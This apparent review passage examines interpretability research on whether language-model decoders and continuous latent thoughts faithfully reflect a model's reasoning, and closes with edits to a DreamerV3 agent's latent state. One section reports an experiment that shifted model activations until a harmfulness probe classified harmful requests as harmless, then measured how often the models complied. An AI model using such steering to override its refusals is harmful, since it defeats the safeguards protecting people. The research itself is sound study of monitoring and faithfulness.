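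Earlier work tested such tools with questions like which currency a country uses or which sport an athlete plays. Averaged over six kinds of question, the trained tool and the text-only baseline each answered 64% correctly on Llama, while Patchscopes answered 38%. On Ministral, another 8-billion-parameter model, the trained tool scored 61%, the baseline 68% and Patchscopes 27%. A good score on these questions therefore doesn't show that a tool has found anything in the vectors beyond the text.

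Li and colleagues also showed how a tool could succeed without extracting any information about the model's reasoning. They trained a network to reconstruct the original text from the vectors, and gave the reconstruction to an ordinary Llama along with the question. That Llama again averaged about 64%. The trained tool may do much the same internally, recovering the text from the vectors and answering from its own knowledge.

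Li and colleagues tested whether the answers reflect the target model's knowledge or the tool's own. They invented people with a home country and favourite foods, sports and so on, and taught these facts only to the target model. The trained tool named the right country 72% of the time when a person's name hinted at the facts, and 3% of the time when the facts were shuffled among the people so that the names didn't help. When the countries, foods and sports were also invented, both tools scored 0% on every kind of question, although the target model had learned the facts.

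They then reversed the arrangement and taught the invented facts to the describing model but not to the target. A faithful tool would have found none of these facts in the target, yet the trained tool gave the "right" answer 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the question. Each question had at most ten possible answers, so guessing would explain the lowest figure but probably not the highest.

These results don't condemn every tool of this kind, since Karvonen and colleagues' activation oracles, which had much broader training, did answer some questions correctly in a similar test with invented people. (Li and colleagues' paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, which lists it as *Do Natural Language Interpretability Methods Convey Privileged Information?*.)

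The baseline is hard to beat for (3 + 4) × 5 − 6, because any competent language model will write "7" after reading the problem. Li and colleagues suggest collecting cases where the target and the describing model would answer the same input differently. For example, a researcher could train the target to treat the plus sign as "add, then add one more", so that it gets 8 from 3 + 4 and answers 34. A decoder that works from the question would still write "7", while one that works from the vector should write "8".

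### Pushing a thought towards a different answer

*Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, which calls continuous thoughts faithful because of their close linear match with written steps, also reports several interventions on Coconut-style models:

| Intervention | Answers that changed | Average change in the log-probability of the target answer |
|---|---|---|
| Remove all thoughts | 10.7% | −0.15 |
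| Keep only the first thought | 8.7% | −0.12 |
| Rotate an early thought towards the answer | 21.5% | +0.85 |
| Move an early thought one step along the gradient | 24.1% | +1.02 |
| Use another problem's thoughts | 2.5% | −0.05 |
| Use another problem's written reasoning | 95.0% | −4.51 |

The rotation typically made the target answer 2.3 times as probable, and the gradient step made it 2.8 times as probable, so a small change to a thought can considerably affect the answer. But the researchers used the target answer to choose the direction of the change. In the example, they would push the thought in whichever direction makes 29 more probable, whether or not that direction has anything to do with the 7. The experiment therefore leaves open whether the decoded steps are what influences the answer.

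The researchers also conclude that exchanging thoughts between problems transfers a reasoning plan, because 48.3% of the exchanges pushed the model toward the other problem's answer. If that figure counts how often the other answer became more probable, chance would give about 50%. Either way, the exchanges changed only 2.5% of the answers, which is weak evidence that they transfer a plan.

Zhang and colleagues came closer to testing whether a reading is faithful. They trained linear probes to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, then shifted the model's vectors until the probe classified a harmful request as harmless. If the model uses what the probe detects, it should start to comply with the request. They used GPT-4o to judge whether the model complied.

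| Model | Written reasoning shifted | Continuous thoughts shifted | All generated tokens shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 50.0% | 5.0% | 100% |
| Llama 2 7B | 57.9% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 11.9% | 9.6% | 100% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 11.9% | 0% | 9.4% |

In the two Llama models, the thoughts had far less influence on compliance than the written reasoning, but in Qwen the difference was small. A second test, aimed at making the models' answers more cheerful, gave a similar result. Shifting Llama 3's written reasoning raised the share of suitable answers from 26% to 100%, while shifting its thoughts raised it from 3% to 3.75%.

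Part of the gap may come from the small number of vectors, since a written argument usually has many more than five tokens. The models had also learned to use their latent thoughts by training on ProntoQA, a logic test on which Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that such thoughts hardly matter. That training gave them little reason to use the thoughts to decide whether to refuse a request.

### Partial use

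A thought can influence an answer without determining it. Aswal and colleagues measured this by running a model on one problem and recording its vectors, then running it on a partner problem with a different answer. During the second run, they overwrote some positions with vectors from the first and measured how far the output moved back towards the first problem's:

effect = 1 − KL(overwritten) / KL(partner)

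Both terms measure how far the output probabilities are from those of the first run. An effect of 1 means the overwritten vectors fully restored the first answer, and 0 means they did nothing.

With GPT-2 on GSM8K, a single thought restored little, but all six together restored a great deal in both Coconut and CODI, even though the model was still given the partner's question. In the example, thoughts from (3 + 4) × 5 − 6 would push the model towards 29 while it was working on (6 + 2) × 9 − 1. On ProsQA the thoughts restored nothing. On the larger Llama, CODI's thoughts still had a strong effect on GSM8K, but Coconut's had almost none.

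Aswal and colleagues also identified the few directions in each thought to which the model's loss was most sensitive. Removing these lowered accuracy on GSM8K, while removing the same number of random directions did not. On ProsQA, removing the sensitive directions made no difference, but amplifying them changed Coconut's answers more often than amplifying random directions did. They conclude that a model's use of its thoughts is a matter of degree.

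The experiment amplified thoughts by up to a factor of 100, which can produce vectors unlike any the model normally computes. It shows that these thoughts could influence the answer under unusual conditions, but not that they normally do. The result on GSM8K is more useful for judging decoders. If a few directions account for most of a thought's influence on the answer, a decoder can describe the rest of the vector accurately and still miss those directions.

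The directions don't come with meanings, so they can't replace a decoder either. Aswal and colleagues suggest using the J-lens to describe them in words. They also cite a case in which J-lens readings suggested a strategy that later interventions did not support.

### Why the studies disagree

*Do Latent Tokens Think?* and *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* reach opposite conclusions from fairly similar results. In both, swapping continuous thoughts between problems changes far fewer answers (17.9% and 2.5%) than swapping written reasoning does (52.8% and 95.0%). Zhang and colleagues treat the swap test as decisive. The other paper gives more weight to the close linear match, which shows only that the steps are decodable, and to steering, which shows that a thought can affect the answer. The two papers disagree mostly about what should count as faithful.

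Much of the remaining difference comes from the task. Removing the thoughts from Coconut on GPT-2 lowers its score by 28 points on GSM8K and 0.2 points on ProsQA. GSM8K's school maths problems seem to need intermediate results that the model can't easily work out in one pass, while ProsQA's logic puzzles apparently don't. MMLU depends heavily on whether the model already knows the relevant facts. In Kshirsagar's chess test, a model can score well by knowing how the pieces move.

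The task probably doesn't fully explain the difference. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* includes GSM8K among its tests, and removing all thoughts changed only 10.7% of the answers. Accuracy fell by 28 points in Aswal and colleagues' Coconut model, so at least 28% of its answers must have changed. Model size may also matter, because *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* uses models of up to 8 billion parameters, and Hao and colleagues had found that Coconut adds less to larger models. But size can't fully explain the difference either, since CODI loses 16 points without its thoughts on GPT-2 and 21 on the larger Llama.

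Where the intervention happens may also matter. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* swaps the thoughts before they enter the first layer, so every layer can combine them with the real question. Aswal and colleagues overwrite vectors between layers, which leaves fewer layers to undo the change. This might explain why thoughts from another problem had almost no effect in the first study and a large effect in the second.

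Aswal and colleagues come closest to separating these factors. They tested two model sizes, two tasks and several training methods. But both models are small, and they trained a separate copy for each task, so some of the difference between tasks may come from the training. They think researchers should treat continuous thoughts as hidden computation until an intervention shows what a particular thought does. The results in the other three papers are consistent with that view.

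### Editing a Dreamer agent's latent state

A DreamerV3 agent is in some ways easier to test than a language model, because its decoder and actor receive the same latent state. A researcher can edit that state once and compare how the decoded image and the actor's action probabilities change, though a change in one need not come with a change in the other.

In the task where a cup must catch a ball, the researcher could record two latent states with the cup in the same place but the ball on different sides, then swap one for the other. The same test would apply to the door, the wall and the key in the maze examples.

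| | The action changes | The action stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| The image changes | The edited content is visible and may guide the action (the ball) | The content is visible but unused here (the colour of a wall) |
| The image stays the same | The image omits something the agent uses (the key in its pocket) | The edit had no effect on either |

Two recorded states differ in many entries, so even when the drawn ball and the cup's movement both change, the decoder and the actor may be responding to different entries. The researcher could instead change one of the 32 multiple-choice variables at a time and check whether the ones that move the drawn ball also move the cup. Random edits of the same size would show how easily the actor reacts to any disturbance.

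An unchanged action doesn't necessarily mean that the decoded thought is unfaithful. If the ball is still far away, the best move may be the same whichever side it is on, so the researcher should choose situations where the right action depends on the ball's side. The critic's estimate might also show an effect when the action doesn't.

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published both halves of this comparison for a Dreamer agent. In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) shifted the hidden states of two other world models, IRIS and DIAMOND, along directions that a probe had linked to object positions and scores in Atari games. The models' predictions changed in step with the shifts, which is evidence that the models use this information to predict, but doesn't show how a policy would respond.

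In *RolloutFaith*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing faithfulness in DreamerV3. They let the world model predict a few steps, then replaced the probabilities from which it draws zₜ with ones computed from the real observation, without changing the memory hₜ. They measured how much closer the decoded images came to the real ones at the edited step and over the next eight.

| Task and measure | Gain at the edited step | Average gain over the next eight steps |
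|---|---|---|
| Crafter, accuracy of the map tiles | 2.71 points | 1.24 points |
| Cartpole, overlap with the real cart and pole | 0.52 points | 0.92 points |
| CoinRun, accuracy of the terrain | 1.06 points | 1.20 points |

The gains are small, but they persist after the edit. To find out how, Yao and colleagues restored one part of the latent state to its unedited value at the next step. Restoring the random part, zₜ, left most of the later effect in place, while restoring the memory, hₜ, removed it. The correction had entered through zₜ and then moved into hₜ. A researcher tracing an edit's effect on later actions would therefore have to avoid altering the memory after the edit.

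They also tried ten methods that work out the edit without the real observation. Most of these helped much less, and 68 of the 90 combinations of method, world model and task (three world models and three tasks) did worse on new test data than on the data used to tune them. States recorded from real situations are therefore a safer source of edits for testing the policy than a learned rule for "move the ball to the right".

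Yao and colleagues used the same actions in the edited and unedited rollouts, so any difference between the images had to come from the edit. Because the actions were fixed, the rollouts could not show whether the edit would change the actor's choice of actions. Testing this would need no new training, because the researchers could give the trained actor each pair of edited and unedited states and compare its outputs. They would have to do this at the edited step or within the imagined rollout, because in live play the encoder receives a real image at the next step and may overwrite the edit before it has any effect.
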